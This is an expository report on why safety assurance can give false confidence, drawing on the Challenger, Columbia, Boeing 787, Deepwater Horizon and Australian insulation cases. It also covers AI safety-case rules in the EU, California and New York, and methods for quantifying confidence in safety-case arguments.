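Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, studied a wider problem than bias in authors. They call a safety activity probatively blind if it gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. Someone must have carried out the activity and meant or believed it to provide new information about safety, but decision-makers' beliefs must have stayed the same. A poster campaign does not qualify, because nobody expects it to reveal anything.

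The study examined four accidents: the battery failures on two Boeing 787 airliners in 2013, the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and four deaths in an Australian government home insulation programme in 2009 and 2010. For each, the researchers used at least one official report and supporting documents, such as interview transcripts, and listed every safety activity mentioned. They then removed activities that raised the alarm but led to no effective response, activities never intended to reveal danger, and activities unconnected to the accident. Sixteen entries remained.

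In November 2006 GS Yuasa, which made the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, drove a steel nail through a battery cell to cause a short circuit. From this single documented test it concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others or start a fire. The test did not reach the battery's highest operating temperature, and it used a development unit that differed from the final design. Thales, which designed the electrical subsystem, based its risk figures on GS Yuasa's conclusion. Boeing relied on Thales's analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed Boeing's. Four organisations had now endorsed the claim, but the only physical evidence for it was still the nail test.

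Rae and Alexander give the predicted rate of a cell venting smoke as less than one in ten billion flight hours. In 2013 the chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board put the prediction at one in ten million. Both failures occurred within the fleet's first 52,000 hours. Even at the higher predicted rate, the chance of two failures in that time was about 1 in 74,000, so the prediction was almost certainly wrong.

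On Deepwater Horizon, people explained away warnings from the tests. The first three of four laboratory tests found the cement for the well unstable, but the staff blamed the test conditions. The fourth finished only after the crew had pumped the cement into the well. When the crew then tested the seal by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe, the pressure rose again, which should have counted as a failure. The crew attributed the rise to a previously unknown "bladder effect", changed the test and declared a pass.

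The 787 case complicates Leveson's argument. Civil aviation is her example of an industry that has an excellent record without safety cases, and Boeing had followed the FAA's certification process. A fixed process can require a company to test for short circuits, but someone still has to decide whether a test with one nail is enough, and that person can be as biased as the author of a safety case.

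One weakness of the definition is that a good test of a safe system also leaves beliefs unchanged, so only the link to an accident separates the sixteen entries from sound work. Rae and Alexander chose accidents in which beliefs about safety mattered, and they had no comparison group of projects that went well. They present seven possible causes as cautious hypotheses, including a strong desire for certainty and closure. Their evidence on that desire is that in all four cases senior managers had expressed concern about safety and asked for reassurance, which their organisations then supplied.

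### Auditors who check documents

*The Audit Society* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, is the standard work on why auditors end up checking paperwork. Power argued that auditors can rarely inspect complex work directly, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then learns to produce whatever the auditors can check. A clean audit reassures outsiders, who may mistake it for a finding about the work itself. The book explains how an audit could miss a danger, but it draws on the rapid growth of auditing in British public life rather than a sample of safety audits, so it cannot show how often this happens.

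Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Rae have studied safety audits more directly. *Audit masquerade* (2024) examines the corrective actions that followed audits and finds that they dealt mostly with documents and administration, and much less with physical hazards. This fits Power's account, but a company with safe equipment and untidy records would produce the same pattern, and a list of corrective actions does not show which hazards the auditors overlooked. *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (2024), by the same researchers, examines what accident investigators say about earlier audits. This evidence is closer to real hazards but, like the Nimrod inquiry, covers only cases that ended in an accident. Their *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (2022) argues that safety documents can reduce safety when people treat a written plan as proof that they control the danger.

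Australia's home insulation programme is a well-documented example. The government funded it as an economic stimulus, and many of the installers were young men new to the trade. Four installers died, two of them electrocuted while fixing foil insulation with metal staples. Until October 2009, auditors inspected less than one per cent of installations. Their task was to detect fraud, so they mostly checked paperwork at their desks, where they could not see whether a staple had gone into a cable.

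Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply Power's argument to AI. They criticise audits and documentation that focus on the model alone as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", because nobody has shown how these lead to safe outcomes. Their evidence comes from past disasters in other industries. It is fair to call such audits unvalidated, but they may still be useful.

### Doubts that disappear on the way up

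During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. A team of engineers estimated the damage with a computer tool called Crater. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before, and the impact was far outside the range of the tests used to check the tool. Crater predicted dangerous damage. The team believed that the tool exaggerated damage, so it used its own judgement and concluded that the damage was acceptable. The team also asked for pictures of the wing to reduce the uncertainty, but nobody passed the request on.

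According to Rae and Alexander, the engineers who concluded that the foam posed no threat to the flight were not very confident in that conclusion, and the uncertainty worried some of them. Most of that worry had gone by the time the result reached the mission's managers. Engineers at the briefing told the accident investigators that management had focused on the answer and not on the large uncertainties behind it. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died.

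Slides for an earlier mission's flight review, in 2002, also left out doubt. They gave a 99 per cent probability that no foam would come off the same part of the tank. The calculation omitted several known losses and counted flights with no record as flights with no loss. The investigators later put the probability of a loss at about 10 per cent, ten times the 1 per cent implied by the slides. A fuller summary would not have restored the doubt, because the calculation itself left it out.

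In the insulation programme, industry representatives told officials about deaths in New Zealand that involved the same foil, but the officials recorded the discussion only as short entries about training. Officials later assured the minister in briefings that a "comprehensive risk assessment" had covered the full range of risks. The consultants who ran the assessment said afterwards that they were not experts on the risks and had only helped the department list them. The department said it was not an expert either and had hired the consultants for their expertise. When asked why he had not found out how high the remaining risk was, the minister replied that the next sentence of his brief described how officials would manage it.

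Qualifications disappeared in these cases, but keeping them might not have changed the decisions, since a manager can see that the uncertainty is wide and still go ahead.

### Closed items and missed deadlines

A launch decision is either yes or no, and organisations often treat the doubts that feed into it as either open or closed. When foam struck a shuttle on the programme's seventh flight, NASA classed the event as an anomaly, which it could close only after someone showed that there was no threat to safety. NASA closed the item before the next flight, after a review that discussed how to repair the damage but did not mention future risk. After a later strike, NASA closed the item as an "accepted risk". The review for Columbia's last flight relied on the review for the flight before it, which relied on that closed item. By then, an engineer who called foam a danger would have had to contradict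 several earlier reviews and the colleagues who had taken part in them.

A manager can approve a launch and attach a list of open doubts, so a yes-or-no decision does not require such a crude record. But the label "closed" could not include such a list, and people at later reviews saw only the label.

The two possible mistakes also differ in how visible their consequences are. When a safety team delays a launch, everyone can see the delay and knows whom to blame, but when it lets a small risk through, usually nothing happens. Foam had been falling off the shuttle since its first mission, yet it completed 111 successful missions before Columbia's last. Each success seemed to confirm to the managers who had accepted the foam loss that they were right.

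There is good evidence that people feel this pressure. Officials in the insulation programme treated its start date of 1 July 2009 as non-negotiable, and one industry representative said he had been told not to "rock the boat". Members of the Columbia team thought their peers and managers might ridicule them if they raised concerns. In Kroll and colleagues' account of the Boeing 737 MAX, business pressure led the company to suppress many safety activities. Such pressure plausibly makes unqualified claims more common in general, but none of this research measures the effect, and Rae and Alexander explicitly do not claim that large public projects cause probative blindness.

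### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger in the cold weather forecast for the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, argued that cold would harden the rubber and make the rings slower to seal. On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more hot gas had blown past the main seal than on any earlier launch. Thiokol's written advice at the start of the call was not to launch with the rings colder than 53°F.

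NASA's managers challenged the data. Gas had also blown past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and Thompson made their case again, until a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without the engineers. After about half an hour, Thiokol returned to the call and recommended a launch, and Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing.

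Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry that reported later that year, that the engineers had to prove that night that the shuttle was not ready to fly, whereas normally a contractor had to show that it was. There was too little data about cold seals to prove either, so the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof, and the usual rule would have stopped the launch.

The page that Thiokol faxed to NASA acknowledged that the rings would be about 20°F colder than on the coldest earlier flight, that harder rings would take longer to seal, and that more gas might get past the first ring. It described the temperature data as inconclusive. It then asserted that the second ring would seal if the first did not, and recommended launching. The fax did not mention the 53°F limit, Thiokol's original advice against launching or the engineers' continuing objection. It also did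 not mention that in 1982 NASA had stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup. A reader would have learned that the effect of cold was somewhat uncertain, but not that the people who understood the seals best thought this was a reason not to launch.

The Rogers Commission found that the officials who gave final approval knew nothing of the original advice or of the engineers' opposition. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. A joint failed the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

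The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years of work with NASA's records and interviews. She found no managers knowingly breaking rules to keep to a schedule. Harsh questioning was normal in NASA's reviews, and Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit that conflicted with its own earlier assurances. In NASA's engineering culture, arguments had to be backed by numbers, and the engineers had little more than a strong suspicion. Over several years, engineers and managers at both organisations had also come to treat damaged O-rings as acceptable because each shuttle returned safely. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Rae and Alexander draw a similar point from her later work, that NASA was willing to put great effort into safety issues but was very reluctant to believe that real safety problems existed.

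The argument that evening had concerned only the flights with damaged seals, although better data were available. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 of those at 63°F or below. This supports Vaughan's view that the engineers' argument, as they presented it, was weak by NASA's standards. But because the burden of proof was reversed, a weak argument that the seals would fail counted as evidence that they would hold, which it was not.

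If the Commission was right, NASA needed to make sure senior officials heard about objections. Vaughan's account implies that this would not have been enough, because officials with the same idea of evidence might have heard the objection and dismissed it.

### The case for a plain answer

A decision-maker who waits for certainty will never approve anything. "Acceptably safe" does not mean "certainly safe", and a manager who says yes may have read every doubt and judged the remaining risk worth taking. An unqualified yes then hides nothing, as long as the record behind it is complete. A bad argument also does not prove that a system is dangerous. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* observed that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe in operation even though the arguments for them have many flaws.

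Peter Wilkinson, who regulated offshore oil and gas in Britain after the Piper Alpha disaster, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that a competent regulator can also reject a weak case. He accepted that confirmation bias matters, and said this is why the British and Australian systems depend so heavily on regulators challenging safety cases. He thought Leveson relied too much on the Nimrod, whose safety case was seriously flawed, and said she gave no source for her claim that offshore oil had a much higher accident rate under safety cases. He added that prescriptive rules also contain an unproved promise that whoever follows them will be safe.

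Wilkinson quotes a literature review that the consultancy Vectra produced in 2003, which found good support for the view that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. For some companies, writing one was the first time they had thought about their operations so systematically. (Wilkinson helped to design the Australian regulator, so he is defending a system that he built.)

Leveson doubts that other countries could afford such regulators. By her figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as installations, Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations, and the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. A regulator can reject a weak case only if someone on its staff can recognise one, and Leveson describes a European regulator who accepted companies' probability calculations because their systems had become too complex for his staff to understand.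 When she asked how they could then know whether the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer.

Neither side can settle the matter with data. *Safety Cases*, a review and research agenda with no sample of its own, calls the evidence for the value of safety cases weak and the risk of confirmation bias credible. The main earlier study of whether they work relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Researchers can't ask a company to build the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli and his co-authors suggest following real projects closely to learn under what conditions safety cases work. They say such research might find that safety cases work when the people writing them expect a regulator to review them rigorously. Wilkinson believes this expectation already makes the difference.

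### What AI laws ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to requiring a safety case. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer whose model could pose large-scale risks must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining in detail why those risks are acceptable. The report must describe the safety margin, which must allow for uncertainty in the assessment, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In Toulmin's terms, the Code requires a rebuttal but does not clearly require a qualifier, because a developer could meet this wording without stating how confident it is in the justification as a whole.

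OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply. In almost the same words as the Code, OpenAI promises a documented justification, including the conditions under which that justification may fail. It also says it treats the result of a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. This is a useful admission of doubt that a bare pass or fail would leave out.

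California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an audit or expressly require developers to state what remains uncertain. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. If a company announced that a model was safe while its own staff had serious unresolved doubts, a court would have to decide whether omitting those doubts was misleading. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows the Californian model and also concentrates on published frameworks and incident reports.

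Illinois has turned to audits with SB 315, and research on safety audits suggests that their value will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its published framework could approve a company that ran every promised test, even if none of the tests could have revealed the danger. To detect this problem, the auditor would have to ask what result would have counted as a failure and whether the test could have produced it.

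## Can confidence in a safety case be given as a number?

The owner of the reactor can calculate a confidence figure from the trials, because each trial either produced a shutdown or did not. The other parts of the safety case depend on judgements, for example that the simulator resembles the plant, and these can't be counted. Since the 1990s engineers have proposed more than a dozen methods for turning such judgements into probabilities and combining them into one figure for the top-level claim. Most of the arithmetic is simple, but engineers still disagree about whether anyone should rely on the results.

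### What the trials establish

The owner's 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 comes from a short calculation. A system that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has a 0.999 chance of handling any one of them, and its chance of handling 4,603 in a row is

0.999^4,603 ≈ 0.009999

This is just under 0.01, and 4,603 is the smallest number of trials for which that is true.

The 99 per cent describes the test procedure, which would pass a system that fails on at least 1 in 1,000 demands less than once in a hundred attempts. It is not the probability that this particular system meets the target, which also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose they thought it 90 per cent likely that the system failed on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands and 10 per cent likely that it had no faults. A faultless system was certain to pass, and the faulty one had a 1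 in 100 chance. After the trials, the probability that the system is faulty is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1), or about 8 per cent, so the engineers should be about 92 per cent sure that it meets its target.

To get a probability for the claim, an engineer has to start from a prior, which states how likely each failure rate was before the trials. A common choice, the uniform prior, treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, the probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 99 per cent. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses the same example with 4,602 demands, the number that a uniform prior requires.

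### The worst case for the next demand

A manager may want to know something simpler, which is how likely the system is to fail the next time the reactor needs it. Bishop and colleagues worked out the worst answer that is consistent with a single statement of confidence. An expert says that the failure probability is at most y, with probability 1 − x, and can say nothing more. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average of all the possible failure rates, weighted by how probable each one is. To make that average as large as possible, assume that the rate is exactly y whenever it is at most y, and that otherwise the system always fails:

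(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For the reactor, x is 0.01 and y is 0.001, so the result is 0.01099, or about 1 in 91. That is about eleven times the claimed rate. The result would be the same for a system picked at random from a hundred, of which 99 fail once in 1,000 demands and one never works. Whoever picked it would be right to be 99 per cent confident that it met the claimed rate, yet the one that never works would account for nearly all the expected failures.

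Since x and y are interchangeable in the formula, the result can never be lower than the doubt x. An expert who is 99 per cent sure can't get a result below 1 in 100, however small the claimed failure rate. To reach 1 in 1,000, the expert would need, for example, 99.91 per cent confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Engineers faced this problem when Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the early 1990s. The plant's safety case originally called for protection software that failed on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the wider case found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Regulators accepted the weaker figure based on how the supplier had produced and analysed the code, and statistical tests supported it only after the plant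 was licensed. Bishop and colleagues recall that, at one stage, people seemed to argue that they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 and could therefore treat 1 in 1,000 as true. By the formula, this would have required 99.91 per cent confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure, and it was unclear how confident anyone was.

The uniform prior gives a much lower figure for the reactor. Under this prior, the chance of failure on the next demand after n trials without a failure is 1/(n + 2), which here is 1/4,605, or about 0.0002. This is one fiftieth of the worst-case figure from the same log. The figures differ because the worst-case formula uses only x and y. It allows a 1 per cent chance that the system always fails, although such a system could not have passed a single trial. With the uniform prior, the log also limits how bad the system could be if it misses its target. Nearly all of the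 remaining 1 per cent probability then lies on failure rates between 1 and 2 in 1,000, and the chance of a higher rate is about 1 in 10,000.

However, the lower figure is not necessarily better, because few engineers would hold a uniform prior. Holding one would mean believing, before the trials, that there was an even chance the software would fail on more than half its demands.

Bishop and colleagues also found an intermediate method, in which the expert states a single level of confidence before the trials and the calculation then takes the trials into account. If the expert starts out 99 per cent sure that the rate is below 0.0005, the worst case starts at 0.0105. A single success cuts the worst case to 0.0030, because it rules out a system that always fails, and fifty successes cut it to 0.00057. The worst case never falls below 0.0005 unless the expert also gives some probability that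 the system has no faults.

For the reactor, the same method gives a worst case barely above 0.001, provided the owner was already 99 per cent sure of 1 in 1,000 before the trials. That earlier confidence has to come from something other than the trial log, such as the quality of the design, because using the log again here would count the same trials twice.

A worst case for one demand also can't be applied separately to each of many. If the owner used 0.011 for each of the year's forty demands, the chance of at least one failure would be 36 per cent. The true worst case is about 5 per cent, which is the 1 in 100 chance that the system never works plus the 4 per cent chance that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail at least once in forty demands.

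### A small doubt about the trials

Every figure so far assumes that the simulated demands resembled real ones and that the automatic checker never missed a failure. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulated demands differed from real ones in some way that matters. The trials then support the claim with a confidence of 0.95 × 0.99, or 94 per cent. Confidence has fallen by only 5 percentage points, but the doubt x has risen about sixfold, from 0.01 to about 0.06, which raises the worst case for the next demand to 0.06 as well.

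The figure from the uniform prior changes even more. If the trials were unrepresentative, the owner has learned nothing from them, and the average failure rate is still the 0.5 at which the prior began. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore

0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

The 5 per cent doubt makes the estimate more than a hundred times worse. Running ten times as many trials would still leave it at 0.025, because more trials of the same kind don't reduce the doubt. An owner who can afford either more trials or a comparison of the simulator with records from working plants, but not both, should therefore pay for the comparison.

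The 0.5 is open to challenge. If the design gives the owner good reason to think that the system would fail on no more than 1 in 50 demands, even of a type that nobody simulated, the estimate falls to about 0.0012. The estimate therefore changes by a factor of twenty depending on a judgement that the 4,603 trials do not inform, and the 5 per cent was also a guess. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about assumptions is generally harder to quantify than doubt about the amount of testing, and is likely to need expert judgement.

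### Eight claims that all have to be true

A complete safety case for the reactor depends on many claims besides the one about the trials. For example, the log must belong to the right version of the software, the checker must detect a late shutdown, and the pressure limit must be correct. Suppose there are eight such claims, all necessary, and the owner is 95 per cent confident in each.

If the claims are independent, the probability that all eight are true is 0.95^8, or about 66 per cent. If nobody knows how they depend on one another, it could be anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent. It is 60 per cent if no two claims can be false together, because the eight doubts of 5 per cent then add up to 40 per cent. It rises to 95 per cent if the claims can only be false all together, for example because of an error in the plant documents that everyone used. To guarantee 95 per cent for the whole set,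 the owner would need more than 99.3 per cent confidence in every claim.

A result of 60 per cent is the probability that the argument works as written. It is also a lower limit on confidence in the conclusion, as long as the conclusion follows from the eight claims. It does not mean that the reactor is 40 per cent likely to be unsafe, because the pressure limit could be slightly wrong and the shutdown system still good enough.

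These calculations are nearly useless for larger arguments, because the resulting confidence in the top claim is always low. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both multiplying confidences and adding doubts, but *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) recommends them only for certain steps. Assurance 2.0 is their stricter form of assurance case. They think the right rule depends on why the author divided a claim into parts. The table applies their rules to three supporting claims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

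| How the three claims relate | Rule | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | 55% |
| All necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each depends on the one before | Multiply the confidences, each given that the earlier claims hold (here 90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the possible problems | Take the average | 85% |
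| All cover the same possible problems | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each covers all the problems by an independent method | Subtract the product of the doubts from 1 | 99.7% |

The answer ranges from 55 to 99.7 per cent depending on the rule, a larger difference than any likely error in the three inputs. Sometimes the right rule is clear, as it is for Barrett and colleagues' estimate of confidence in a claim that a company would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. The company would have to detect a new type of attack (48 per cent), revise its safety case (81 per cent) and take the system offline (56 per cent). Each step matters only if the earlier ones succeed, so the right rule is to multiply the three figures, which gives about 22 per cent.

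Other choices are harder to defend. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. If the two methods are independent, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, and confidence rises to 99.5 per cent. They then multiply this by 90 per cent, their confidence that the methods are independent and sufficient, and get 89.5 per cent. They comment that a second method adds little when confidence in independence and sufficiency is low. But extra favourable evidence should not reduce confidence, and this result is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone. By this calculation, an owner would do better to leave the second method out of the safety case.

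### Passing confidence up an argument

Three families of methods deal with dependence or ignorance more explicitly than these rules. One is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow for a dependence. The assessor supplies a probability for each node that has no incoming arrows. For every other node, the assessor supplies a table of its probabilities under each combination of values of the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Software then calculates how evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others.

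A small network for the reactor might have nodes for the software, the checker and the log. Suppose the owner initially thinks it 90 per cent likely that the software is good and 95 per cent likely that the checker works. Good software always passes. Bad software has a 1 in 100 chance of passing if the checker works, and is certain to pass if it does not. After one clean log, the probability that the software is bad is about 0.7 per cent. The engineers then repeat all the trials and get a second clean log. If they treat the two logs as independent, the probability falls to 0.04 per cent. But both logs depend on the same checker, and a network that accounts for this gives 0.55 per cent, only slightly lower than after one log.

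Bayesian networks are attractive mainly because they can represent a shared weakness, but they need a lot of information. A node with eight yes-or-no inputs has a table of 256 rows, and for most safety arguments nobody has the data to fill it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the probabilities in their own worked network as "plucked from the air", and say that the relationships among the values matter more than the values themselves.

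Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some probability uncommitted. An ordinary probability calculation treats any probability not assigned to a claim as the probability that the claim is false. Here the owner might assign 94 per cent to the claim about the failure rate, assign nothing to its being false, and leave 6 per cent uncommitted. The confidence is then a range from 94 to 100 per cent, and the owner no longer has to invent a failure rate for the case in which the trials were unrepresentative. The assessor supplies these amounts for each item of evidence and chooses a rule for combining them at each step. The usual rules assume that the items are independent, which is often untrue in a safety case because the same people and tools produce much of the evidence.

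Subjective logic builds on the same idea. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and a base rate, which is the probability to fall back on when there is no evidence. An assessor with r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones usually calculates them as follows:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no observations, the uncertainty is 1. With fifty successes and fifty failures, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and the uncertainty is 0.02. Both opinions imply a 50 per cent chance of success next time, but only the second has good evidence behind it. For the reactor's 4,603 successes and a base rate of one half, the implied chance of failure on the next demand is 1/4,605, the same as with the uniform prior. The method therefore extracts no more information from the trials than the uniform prior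 does, but it keeps missing evidence visible further up the argument. Its weakness is that someone has to supply an opinion for every step in the argument as well as for every item of evidence.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested twelve such methods from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used weighted averages. For each method, the researchers tried to reproduce the inventors' example, then changed the example to see whether the method would give an absurd result. They kept the inventors' weights and rules wherever they could, so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the method.

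They found absurd results for nine of the twelve methods. Two of the other three had no example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was not suitable for varying.

Six of the nine allowed good evidence about one thing to hide bad evidence about another. In a Dempster-Shafer example, an argument covered 21 hazards, and the support for its top-level claim was 0.80. When Graydon and Holloway supposed that the evidence about one hazard was almost worthless, the support fell only to 0.77, which was still acceptable by the method's own standard. A manager who saw only that score would have no reason to investigate, whereas an engineer who learned that a safety check had failed would want to know why before anyone operated the system.

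The same example also showed that the score depended on how the author had divided up the hazards. When the researchers merged nineteen of the hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the support dropped from 0.77 to 0.08. In a Bayesian method, when they reduced confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 per cent to 86 per cent. Another method scored a hazard log with a questionnaire that asked whether there was information on the competence of the staff, so two engineers with a well-documented history of incompetence could have earned a very high score.

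Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence in favour of the methods. Most of the inventors offered only a single example with a plausible answer. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students, whose judgements differed from the method's results by about one step on a five-step scale. When the same student judged the same argument twice, the two judgements differed by about as much. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate, while the rest were neutral. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody could justify relying on any of these methods to decide whether a critical system should operate.

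This conclusion is sound but limited. A counterexample proves that a method sometimes fails, and someone who reads only the final score can't tell when. But the study didn't test unaided judgement in the same way, so it can't show that the methods are worse. Graydon and Holloway accept that a flawed method might still beat the alternatives, but they put the burden of proof on its inventors. They suggest checking whether different assessors get similar scores from the same argument, whether different but equally good arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores later have fewer accidents.

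Bloomfield and Rushby have replied that these counterexamples do not affect their 2025 method. Much of its protection comes from a review before any calculation, in which they require a logically sound argument and answers to every serious objection. A hazard with worthless evidence should therefore stop the process before there is a score. That is a sensible precaution, but it means that assessors would find the problem through the logical review rather than the number. Bloomfield and Rushby's averaging rule, applied to 21 equally important hazards with 90 per cent confidence about 20 of them and none about the last, would still give 86 per cent. Even a method that avoided every known counterexample would need the kind of evidence from practice that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

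### Using scores to find weak points

Some recent work asks less of the numbers. A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records how far the result moves, so that engineers can see where further work would help most. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, illustrate this with an algorithm for which engineers have both test results and a formal proof. They are 90 per cent sure of the test results, but give them a strength of only 17 per cent as support for the claim. They are 50 per cent sure of the proof, which would settle the matter if it were correct. If either can support the claim independently, the combined confidence is

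1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.50 × 1.00) ≈ 0.58

Perfect test records would raise this figure by less than one percentage point. A careful review that made the engineers 90 per cent sure of the proof would raise it to 92 per cent. Even if every input were somewhat wrong, the advice would still be to review the proof first.

An ordinary analysis of this kind follows the branches of the argument and can overlook a weakness that several branches share. Hobbs and his co-authors became interested in the problem when someone discovered, after a safety case had been issued, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which put every result that depended on it in doubt. They therefore attached extra facts to each item of evidence, including who produced it and with what equipment, and who approved it and when. Their example, a safety case for a train control system, had 58 claims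 and 42 items of evidence.

A program then searched for suspicious patterns and found that one person had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it, and had also approved almost all the verification reports. When the program reduced confidence in everything this person had approved, confidence in the top-level claim fell by 67.68 per cent. The decimals are spurious, and the paper itself warns elsewhere against such precision. It treats confidence levels as starting points to vary, and uses ratios instead of absolute values. The company would have had the same reason to get a second person to check the reports if the fall had been 50 per cent. On the Nimrod project, where an adviser signed off reports that it had not read, a search like this could at least have shown how much depended on the adviser's approval.

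In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) address another weakness, that a score may mean different things in different parts of one argument. Graydon and Holloway had noticed that three of the twelve methods they examined scored evidence by itself. But the reactor's test log is good evidence about sudden rises in pressure and poor evidence about slow ones, so a single score for the log has no clear meaning.

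Herd and colleagues express every score as an opinion, in the sense of subjective logic, about whether a statement is true. Each step in the argument also has two opinions about how credible its conclusion is, one if the supporting claim is true and one if it is false. The calculation depends on the type of step, with one operation for claims that must all hold, another for alternatives, and a third for several sources of evidence about the same claim. The safety case's author can keep the conclusion conditional on an assumption all the way up the argument, as in "safe, provided that crews never leave a sensor channel switched off", or can include the doubt about the assumption once and mark it as used, so that nobody subtracts it again higher up.

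Herd and colleagues' worked example has three items of evidence and gives each step a belief of 0.95. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top-level claim is only 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 is uncertainty from the steps. With more realistic evidence, belief is 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21. Two engineers who disagree about such a result can use the method to trace their disagreement to a particular step. They can't use it to check whether 0.95 was the right value, which Herd and colleagues chose only for illustration. Herd and colleagues note that their calculations assume independent evidence, although several measurements of an AI model often come from the same data. They also say that few practitioners use methods of this kind, mainly because of the effort and the lack of guidance.

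### Is there one thing to measure?

Supporters of numbers point out that people who approve a system already act on some level of confidence, whether or not they state it. After Sizewell B, a British government advisory group on nuclear safety recommended that regulators define how much confidence an adequate safety case requires. During its discussions, somebody proposed requiring owners to be "as confident as reasonably practicable", in addition to keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not adopted the idea of formally demonstrating confidence when Bishop and colleagues wrote. Regulators also accept weaker evidence for less critical systems, and numbers help in deciding how much weaker it can be.

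Graydon and Holloway object that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. A manager who would recognise "fairly confident" as a judgement may mistake "94 per cent" for a test result. The space shuttle slides that gave a 99 per cent probability of no foam loss are an example of this danger. Graydon and Holloway also found that few of the papers explained what to do with a score. Without that explanation, a regulator cannot tell whether 80 per cent is enough.

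A deeper objection is that confidence has several parts that no single scale can capture, as Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). They want assessors to consider separately how well the evidence and argument support the claim, how hard anyone has tried to find objections, and what doubts remain. Two safety cases could both score 90 per cent even if critics had spent months attacking one and had never seen the other. Bloomfield and Rushby published the method for calculating confidence three years later. They see no contradiction, because they calculate a number only for cases that have already passed the other examinations.

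Their position seems the most defensible, but it leaves the practical problem of what to report. The reactor's owner can defend the 99 per cent because a sceptic can recount the trials and repeat the calculation. The 5 per cent doubt about the simulator is an opinion, and another competent engineer might say 1 per cent or 20. Once the owner combines the two into a single 94 per cent, a reader can no longer separate the result of the trials from the opinion about the simulator.

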